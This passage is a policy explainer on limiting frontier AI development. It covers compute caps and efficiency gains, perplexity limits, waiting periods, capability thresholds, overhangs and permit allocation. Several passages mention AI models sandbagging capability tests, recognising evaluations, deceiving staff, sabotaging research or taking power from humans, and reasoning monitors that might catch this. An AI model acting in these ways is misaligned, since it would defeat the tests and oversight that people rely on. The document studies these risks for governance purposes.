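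In the MIRI draft, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The developer would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions, including for runs above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

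An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium, partly modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they considered models trained with that much compute safe with the algorithms of 2025, and because the limit left some room for progress. By their count, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so the 10²³ limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

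The draft also ties its ceilings to hardware. Anyone could own up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Under favourable assumptions, 16 chips would perform 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

### How a fixed cap weakens

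A cap measured in FLOP becomes less restrictive as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP permits a model that would have required C × gᵗ FLOP when the cap was set.

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, after two years:

- If g = 3, developers can train models that would have taken 10²⁶ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.
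- If g = 6, the figure is 10²⁶ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first case and 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the second. The second cap is slightly less than the compute DeepSeek used to train V3.

Limits on hardware weaken in the same way. If g is 3, two H100s could do after two years what once took 18 H100s, which is more than the MIRI draft originally allowed. If g is 6, a single H100 would exceed that allowance. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable. In a related example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, software improves so fast that soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices can afford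 to train such models themselves.

### Estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate of g comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pretraining computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That gives a g of about 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3).

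Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 for recent models, from later work by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As another check on progress, Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rose when computation stayed the same. Their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their scale, with a median of around 0.4.

The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It matches estimates of training computation to scores on a widely used index of model capability. For each level of capability, it identifies models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, then measures how fast the requirement fell. An average weighted by the author's judgement gives a factor of about 60 a year, so the requirement halves every two months. In the paper's online discussion,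 the author trusts the median more because a few unusual models affect it less. Several capability levels without those models gave factors of 16 to 26, which one commenter considered reasonable or slightly high.

| Estimate | g | What a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP permits after two years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate, slow end | 1.8 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2024 estimate, centre | 2.7 | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |
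| Later estimate for recent models | 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Catch-up estimate | 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

The last two columns of the table are calculated from studies that measured different things. The 2024 paper measured pretraining efficiency. The catch-up estimate includes gains from post-training and measures how quickly others match a level that somebody has already reached. A regulator who sets a cap to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach needs a catch-up estimate. However, some of the catch-up speed probably comes from distilling stronger models, which would contribute less if the cap prevented anyone from building them.

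Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of roughly 8, 6 and 7½ months. One concerns training, one is a guess by Amodei, and one comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied how much people pay to run models. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. It attributed only about a factor of three to better algorithms, and much of the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Falling running costs are a poor guide to how fast a training cap weakens, because a developer can spend more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run.

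### Whether a cap would slow its own erosion

All these estimates come from years in which computation was growing rapidly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that matter more as models get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, efficiency would improve more slowly for developers held to a fixed amount of computation than the historical figures suggest. However, the finding rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

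Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives evidence for the same conclusion. Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and ran small tests, and found that the largest improvements had needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm. Developers could not have just discovered them in small models and scaled them up. A strict cap would make such discoveries harder if it covered experiments as well as finished models.

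*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most of the improvement at the frontier came from more computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold in the period studied, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers added a factor of only 7.5. Below the frontier, the computation needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. A cap might therefore hold back the most advanced models fairly well for some time, but give much less protection against less advanced models whose capabilities still worry governments.

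According to the same analysis, one developer may need up to 61 times as much computation as another to reach the same capability. A single cap on computation would therefore let the most efficient firm train much more capable models than its competitors could. If that firm's methods leaked, a competitor that had needed 61 times as much computation could make almost four years of ordinary progress at once, assuming g = 3.

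Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. A regulator who lowered the cap by a third every few months could fall well behind after one such discovery.

### Post-training and inference

Critics of compute caps argue that pretraining no longer drives most AI progress, and the spending estimates Qian cites support them. This is a serious objection to a cap on pretraining alone, but a cap on total compute across all stages of training would still count the reinforcement learning that has taken pretraining's place.

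Inference is harder to bring under a training cap. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and their results improve as they use more computation. A trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ if it first generates a million tokens of reasoning. This computation counts as training only if the developer uses the output to improve a model.

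Barnett points out that if dangerous results require very large amounts of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters. But a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If the model is dangerous on those few chips, a cap on the next training run comes too late to prevent the danger.

Governments could still use a training cap to limit how capable a model is before post-training and inference improve it. The cap's effect depends on how closely pretraining determines the final result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this. It uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers can reach with a given pretraining budget and the post-training methods of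 the time. Repeating the estimate shows whether the same budget now produces higher scores. A regulator could do this often, because the paper's sampling method needs only about 20% of the full testing effort.

### Falling caps and combined measures

The most direct fix is a cap that falls on a schedule, from C to C/gᵗ after t years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. But the government has to choose g in advance. If it assumes 3 and the true figure is 6, the cap is four times too high after two years. If it assumes 6 and the true figure is 3, the cap is four times too low and blocks models no more capable than the original limit allowed. A falling cap also applies to more people each year, because universities and small companies can afford runs of 10²⁴ FLOP more easily than runs of 10²⁶.

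A threshold meant to identify only the few largest developers has to rise as ordinary training runs grow, or it will cover firms that are nowhere near the frontier. A single number cannot serve both this purpose and one that requires the threshold to fall over time.

Governments could adjust the limits as evidence arrives instead of following a fixed schedule. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, though its procedure takes longer.

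Scher and colleagues would also try to reduce g by restricting research that makes general-purpose models cheaper to train or more capable. They concede that such bans are controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a long halt could not work without them. Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. The rules would then cover what scientists may study, as well as large computers. The research restrictions would also be much harder to enforce once AI models could do the research themselves.

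Other proposals combine computation thresholds with tests of the model or facts about the company. ControlAI's proposed regulator would use benchmarks of general intelligence alongside its FLOP threshold, and would ban certain capabilities, such as unauthorised self-replication, in models of any size. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the US federal draft that became the FRONTIER Act placed its main duties on developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Saxena, the version introduced in July would set duties according to what a system can do. A revenue test would continue to exempt small developers as training becomes cheaper. Capability tests can catch efficient models that fall below the FLOP threshold, but a limit on computation would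 still be useful for stopping a run before it starts.

The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published in the House in early December 2026, would leave the choice of measure to officials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit the growth of capabilities or "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is one such input, so the office could cap the amount used in a training run, a firm's total or the share that it uses for research, and revise the cap later. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Let g be the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. After 18 months, a FLOP limit written into the law would permit models that had needed about 5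 times as much computation at the start if g were 3, and about 15 times as much if g were 6.

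## Limits on the pace of progress

In the second half of 2026, researchers and company executives proposed several ways to limit the speed of progress more directly than a cap on FLOP does. A regulator could cap the share of a company's computation that goes into improving models, or limit how well a new model may predict text. It could also make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one, or let them pass certain levels of capability only when their safeguards are good enough.

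### Capping the share of computation for research

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a cap on all computation that makes models more capable. It would cover training, experiments with algorithms and data, and any use of existing models to help with either. Projects that improve both safety and capabilities would also count, so a company could not escape the cap by describing its research as safety work.

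Each company would log every job on its chips and convert the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. AI models and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, in audited disclosures like those that Lifland proposes. Companies could start doing this voluntarily, and a law could later make it compulsory. Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with an imaginary company:

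| Use of computation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The second and third rows count towards the cap and add up to 66% before the shift and 20% after it.

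Dean and Larsen estimate that a slightly stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for the very rapid progress they expect once AI models do most AI research. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking power from humans, so they want governments to use the year to set up a more durable regime.

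The estimate depends on how much computation companies now spend on research, how fast they add chips, and how strongly progress responds to computation. Reducing research's share of computation from 66% to 15% cuts research computation by a factor of 4.4. Growth makes up for that cut in about 16 months if a company's total computation triples every year, or in about 26 months if it doubles. The effect of computation on progress is the hardest assumption to check, because progress also depends on researchers' ideas and on the help they get from AI.

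The AI Futures Project, where Larsen works, used a more explicit model for its August plan. The plan would require companies to use at least 70% of their computation for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The project assumed that these minimums would start when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computation would, so the companies would progress as if they had 10%. If the side effects of safety research were twice as large, the figure would be 15%, and the plan would slow progress less.

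Publication is meant to spare auditors from having to decide which research is really about safety, because a company that used this computation for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

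Both plans leave companies some ways to cheat. A company could misclassify its research, or pay an outside firm to generate training data on chips that do not count towards its total. It could also train on the answers its models give to customers. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Dean and Larsen would allow training on customer data but count it towards the cap.

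Even with perfect compliance, a constant percentage may delay progress at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project says most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak, when a slowdown matters least. It proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the minimums as models improve.

### Limiting perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on how well models predict text in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. His measure is perplexity, which engineers calculate on text that they kept out of the training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

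Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token. Suppose two models predict the same four tokens:

| | Probabilities of the correct tokens | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Model B | 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

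Model B predicts better. On average, its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens, compared with about three for Model A. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI reports the average before the exponential is taken, which engineers call log-perplexity or loss. On the company's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

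Some earlier research supports the idea that abilities depend on loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on various tasks, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain value. But these models all used the same training data and the same way of dividing text into tokens, unlike models from competing companies.

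Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

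### Problems with a perplexity limit

Pachocki himself lists four difficulties, starting with comparison between companies. Scores are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-character text a total negative log-probability of 200. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their averages per token are 0.8 and 1.0, even though they predict the text equally well. A regulator could remove this difference by dividing by the number of characters instead, which gives 0.2 for both models. But a developer that trains mainly on code will still do better on a test made of code. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

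His second difficulty is that perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. A regulator cannot tell from a score of 0.75 whether the model can break into a bank, and would need other tests to find out what it can do. Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate, PYMNTS reports.

The third is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning has made models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress the company made in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more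 effect now.

The last difficulty is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss. Suppose this minimum loss is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.94 then removes about an eighth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half. If a regulator lowered the limit in equal steps, each step would therefore allow a larger jump in capability than the last.

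Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could manipulate the measure, since a company under a limit wants its powerful model to look like a poor predictor. Their example is a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

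An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a company could use a less obvious one. For example, it could make a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 assign a probability of one in a million to one out of every hundred correct tokens, which would raise its score to about 0.83. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, for example if a company switched to a training method that no longer predicted one token at a time.

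Larsen and colleagues worry less than Pachocki about comparison, because they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They take more seriously the third difficulty, that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to turn them into superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. They would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, since companies could amend the standard as they found its faults. They prefer other ways of slowing progress and see perplexity as one part of a larger set of rules.

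### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's "speed limit" would apply to the use of a finished model. His outline for legislation would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News explains that the delay would give human researchers time to study the new model's behaviour before it influenced the next one.

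Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security work if it has found it safe for internal use. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he wants in law. Competition helps explain the difference. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling even six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose its whole lead.

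The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it in their research. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, so society would have more time to prepare. The rule would also delay the point at which a model becomes capable enough to sabotage AI research or pass its goals on to the next model.

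A wait has little effect while humans do most of the research, but it matters more as AI speeds up. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each generation had to wait before starting work on the next:

| Waiting period | Six months of work per generation | One month of work per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4 |
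| 90 days | 1.3 | 3 |
| Nine months | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If research sped up to twelve generations of models a year, a 90-day wait for each generation would cut that to three, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow eight. These figures overstate the delay, because employees and older models could continue research during the wait. A wait removes fewer generations when progress is slower, so people who expect little speed-up might accept the rule, as the AI Futures Project points out.

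A law would have to define when the wait begins. Developers often update a model many times, and they could argue that no single update made it "much more capable". But if every update restarted the wait, a small correction could keep a model out of research for another 90 days. A regulator could compare each version with the last one that had completed its wait, so that several small improvements would add up to a large one.

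Auditors would also have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. A new model might write software for the whole company, including its researchers, or make a discovery during safety work that also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw these lines with practice. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to evade.

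### Thresholds that depend on safeguards

Under Amodei's fifth principle, authorities would block the training or deployment of a model that passed a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels, and Amodei does not propose any. The principle would not set a fixed delay.

Companies have used a voluntary version of this idea for several years. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure customers cannot easily get that help. People can agree on what should happen when such a model arrives even if they disagree about when it will. By September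 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies of this kind.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, partly because dangerous models will probably need less computation over time, according to a policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would first apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and also have large AI revenues or research budgets, then move towards capability thresholds. A capability threshold would not weaken as training became more efficient, and companies with good safeguards could continue without delay.

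On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. OpenAI's proposal also includes thresholds that developers could pass only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. To pass the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. The company would measure capability with perplexity and other tests.

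Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei by arguing that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals they intended, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Good safeguards would therefore not always be enough to justify a more capable model.

But they rely on agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. Their essay does not set an initial limit or say who would verify compliance or punish violations, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Without those details, a company under pressure from a competitor could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

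Capability thresholds also depend on reliable tests, and a model developed enough to test can already be stolen. Testing partly trained versions would reduce this risk but not remove it. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests that matter. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the same kind of task and checking whether hidden ability appeared. Pachocki expects a related problem, models recognising when they are being tested, to get worse as models improve.

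Judging the safeguards may be harder still. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for risk assessments and outside testing but doubts that either would be very effective. He does not know how a law could require risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. Companies would pass each threshold on schedule if officials accepted weak reports, but the threshold would become an indefinite ban if officials demanded proof that nobody knew how to provide. Nobody can therefore predict how long a delay this design would cause.

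### Limiting the risk itself

Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have the government regulate risk directly instead of using capability as a proxy. Several independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a future period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would require the weighted average of these estimates to stay below a maximum.

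The group's example is a 1% risk per company per month. If three companies each posed that risk, and the risks were independent, the total would reach 40%, the group's illustrative figure for strict limits, after about 17 months. The group admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

This design would reward companies for changes that don't count under the other limits. A company could lower its assessed risk by using a safer training method, even one ten times less efficient, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its staff. If it had strong evidence that a more capable model was safe, it could use that model for further safety research.

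However, a limit on monthly risk would require assessors to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. The limit may also give companies little reason to invest in safety research that takes years to produce results. The AI Futures Project still considers this the best system if the assessors are competent, but thinks it would take longer to prepare than a limit on computation.

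### How limits build up an overhang

Spare chips are only one form of overhang. Larsen and colleagues find that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates an overhang, but that its form varies:

| Limit | What builds up | How it could speed up progress later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computation | Chips that serve customers instead of research | Companies move the chips back to research |
| Perplexity | Better pretraining methods that companies have not used in a large run | Companies use several years of improvements in one run |
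| Waiting period | Finished models that companies may not yet use for research | The models start work on their successors |
| Capability threshold | Better methods for pretraining and post-training | Companies apply all of them at once |

The entry for capability thresholds assumes that research continues while a company improves its safeguards. The overhang would then be larger than under a perplexity limit, because a perplexity limit lets companies use better post-training as soon as they discover it.

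A cap on research computation makes chips available for a later surge, but it also slows the discovery of new methods, because researchers have less computation for experiments. To move the chips back to research, the company would have to stop serving some of its customers. Even so, a company that raised research from 15% back to 66% of its computation would have 4.4 times as much computation for research almost immediately, in addition to any chips it had bought in the meantime.

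Better algorithms are easier to hide and steal. A company could discover them in small experiments and keep them secret until the limit ended. If someone leaked them, companies and governments outside the agreement could use them immediately. The overhang from a waiting period is limited because each model becomes available when its own wait ends. With a 90-day wait, a company would never have more than 90 days' worth of unused models, though someone could steal one during that time.

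### When an overhang cancels the time gained

According to Larsen and colleagues, an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained beforehand. An invented scale shows how this can happen. Suppose models improve by one point a month and become dangerous at 24 points. When they reach 12 points, the government slows them to a quarter of a point a month for a year. They are at 15 points when the limit ends, and the result depends on what happens next:

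| Scenario | Time from 12 to 15 points | Time from 15 to 24 points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Limit, then normal speed | 12 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| Limit, then three times normal speed | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| Limit, then an immediate jump | 12 months | None | 12 months |

With no overhang, the limit gives researchers nine more months. If progress is three times as fast afterwards, they gain only three, because they get nine more months with the weaker models but six fewer with the stronger ones. If a month with the stronger models is worth more than one and a half months with the weaker ones, the limit does more harm than good by this measure. If capabilities jump immediately afterwards, the limit gains no time, and researchers lose every month they would have spent with models between 15 and 24 points.

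According to the AI Futures Project, one reason to value the later months more is that more capable models can help with safety research and government. Researchers can also study problems in them that weaker models do not have. But even without better models, a company can use a slowdown to improve its security, and a government can use it to hire inspectors or negotiate with China. If those tasks matter most, a limit could be useful even if progress later catches up completely.

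Governments could reduce the jump by lifting a limit gradually, for example by raising a 15% cap on research computation a few percentage points at a time and testing new models before each increase. Larsen and colleagues also point out that the jump never happens if the limit stays in place. Neither approach would restrain someone outside the regime who had stolen better algorithms, so Larsen and colleagues would combine a perplexity limit with limits on research into more efficient pretraining.

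## Who gets the permits

A government that limits training must also decide which companies may train. If there are more applicants than permits, it can favour firms that have trained models before (grandfathering), sell the permits at auction, draw lots, or choose the applicants with the best safety plans. Under any of these methods, it can also let holders sell their permits to other companies.

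A permit costs the government almost nothing to issue but may be worth billions to the company that gets it. The profit that exists only because permits are limited is called a scarcity rent, and who receives it depends on how the permits are allocated.

Suppose that five laboratories each want to carry out one large training run, and the law allows three runs a year:

| Laboratory | Expected profit from the run, before paying for a permit | Has trained a frontier model before |
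|---|---|---|
| A | $9 billion | No |
| B | $7 billion | Yes |
| C | $5 billion | Yes |
| D | $4 billion | No |
| E | $2 billion | Yes |

The three most profitable runs are those of A, B and C, which are worth $21 billion together.

### Free permits for existing firms

Under grandfathering, a firm submits records of its past activity and receives permits in proportion. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the formula that emissions trading systems use:

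Allowance = γ × H

H is the firm's activity in a baseline period, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the government lowers over time. If γ were 0.9, a laboratory that had used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the baseline year would receive 1.8 × 10²⁶. A new firm would receive nothing. In the example, B, C and E would get the three permits free and keep all the rent, and their runs would earn $14 billion instead of the possible $21 billion.

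If companies know in advance which year's training will determine their allowances, they have a reason to train as much as they can in that year, because every extra 10²⁶ FLOP adds 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year to their later allowances. A government can prevent this by choosing a year that has already ended, but this favours firms that were large at the time.

Governments like free permits partly because existing firms are less likely to fight a law that gives them something valuable. Bornstein and Bedi also point to the risk that firms will move to places with laxer rules. An AI company could respond to a costly permit by training abroad.

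The first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, is the best-known test of free allocation. Each covered power station or factory had to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted, and companies could trade allowances. EU law required governments to give away at least 95% of them. Governments had no verified record of past emissions, so they relied heavily on figures from the companies, which had a strong incentive to overestimate.

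The first audited figures, in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more allowances for 2005 than they needed. The price fell from about €30 a tonne in April to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not carry allowances over into the next phase, so by the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents. Part of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions, but the limit was too loose to keep a price on carbon.

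Power companies made large profits from their free allowances while the price was high. At €20 a tonne, a coal-fired station that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses €18 of allowances for each megawatt-hour it generates. The company could have sold those allowances, so it counts them as a cost and raises its electricity price, even though it paid nothing for them. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100% of the allowance price. The consultancy IPA Energy put the windfall for British generators at about £800 million a year.

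Most power companies have had to buy their allowances since 2013. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) reports that regulators tightened the cap after the early failure, and that emissions covered by the system have fallen by roughly 47%. Other policies, including renewable energy subsidies, contributed to that fall.

A government that gave away training permits could make two mistakes. It could set the total without audited records of computation, which would let companies persuade it to choose a limit too high to restrict training. It could also expect free permits to keep AI cheap for customers, but a laboratory protected from competition can charge whatever its customers will pay.

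### Auctions and lotteries

In the simplest auction, each laboratory bids for a permit, and the three highest bidders win and all pay the highest losing bid. A laboratory does best by bidding what the permit is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it pays. A, B and C would win and each pay $4 billion, the amount D bid. The government would receive $12 billion, and the three laboratories would keep $9 billion.

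Before an auction, a firm has to raise money and estimate what its training run will earn, but it gains nothing by inflating its past training. With so few bidders, firms may try to collude. If A, B and C paid D to stay away, the highest losing bid would fall to E's $2 billion, and the government would collect $6 billion less.

In a lottery, a firm only has to enter. Each laboratory in the example has a 60% chance of a permit, so the runs earn 0.6 × $27 billion = $16.2 billion on average, and both A and B miss out one time in ten. The winners keep the rent. A lottery encourages firms to enter before they have serious plans, and a large company might enter several times through subsidiaries.

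China's two largest cities, Shanghai and Beijing, ration new car licences by different methods, which allows a rare comparison. Beijing has limited new licences since 2011 to reduce traffic and pollution, and it distributes them by a lottery whose winners may not sell them. Shanghai auctions its licences.

In *Better Lucky Than Rich*, Shanjun Li (2018) estimated what Beijing lost by not auctioning car licences. Nobody there bid for a licence, so he had to work out what licences were worth to different households. According to a working version of the paper (Li, 2014), he combined car sales in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Tianjin with surveys of buyers' incomes. Nanjing and Tianjin had no quota at the time, so their sales indicated how the market would have developed without one. He then used a model of car demand to compare a lottery with an auction.

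Li found that the lottery cost society 30 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) in 2012, because many licences went to people who valued them much less than others did. An auction would also have raised nearly 20 billion yuan for the city. Other researchers surveyed lottery participants about what they would pay and estimated a similar gain from switching to an auction, about 32 billion yuan.

The lottery's one advantage was that it caused less pollution than an auction would have, because the people who would pay most for a licence tend to have higher incomes, drive more and buy cars that use more fuel. Li valued this at 7 billion yuan in the working version, against a misallocation cost of nearly 43 billion. The published total is somewhat smaller, but the conclusion is the same.

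| | Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Lottery, no resale | Monthly online auction |
| New licences per month | About 20,000 | About 10,000 |
| How hard it was to get one | Odds fell from 1 in 10 in January 2011 to 1 in 100 by the end of 2013 | Average winning bid passed 92,000 yuan in March 2013, more than many small cars cost |
| City revenue in 2012 | None from bids | Over 6.7 billion yuan |

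Liu and Li modelled households that plan ahead, and found that the lottery also led them to enter at least four years earlier, on average, than they would have applied if anyone could get a licence. The effects of timing accounted for more than half of the total loss. AI companies would probably also apply for permits well before they had the chips or the staff to use them.

An auction of car licences favours rich households, which is a good reason to prefer a lottery even if the lottery wastes money. This objection to auctions is weaker for companies, because a start-up with a promising design can raise money from investors to buy a permit, though its financing costs may be higher than an established firm's. A government could also combine the two methods. According to the economist Brian Viard, Guangzhou auctions half of its car licences and allocates the rest by lottery.

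### What resale changes

If holders can freely sell their licences, Viard argues, the licences end up with the people who value them most, however the government first issued them. The same would happen in the example. At any price between $4 billion and $5 billion, only A, B and C would want a permit. Suppose the price settles at $4.5 billion:

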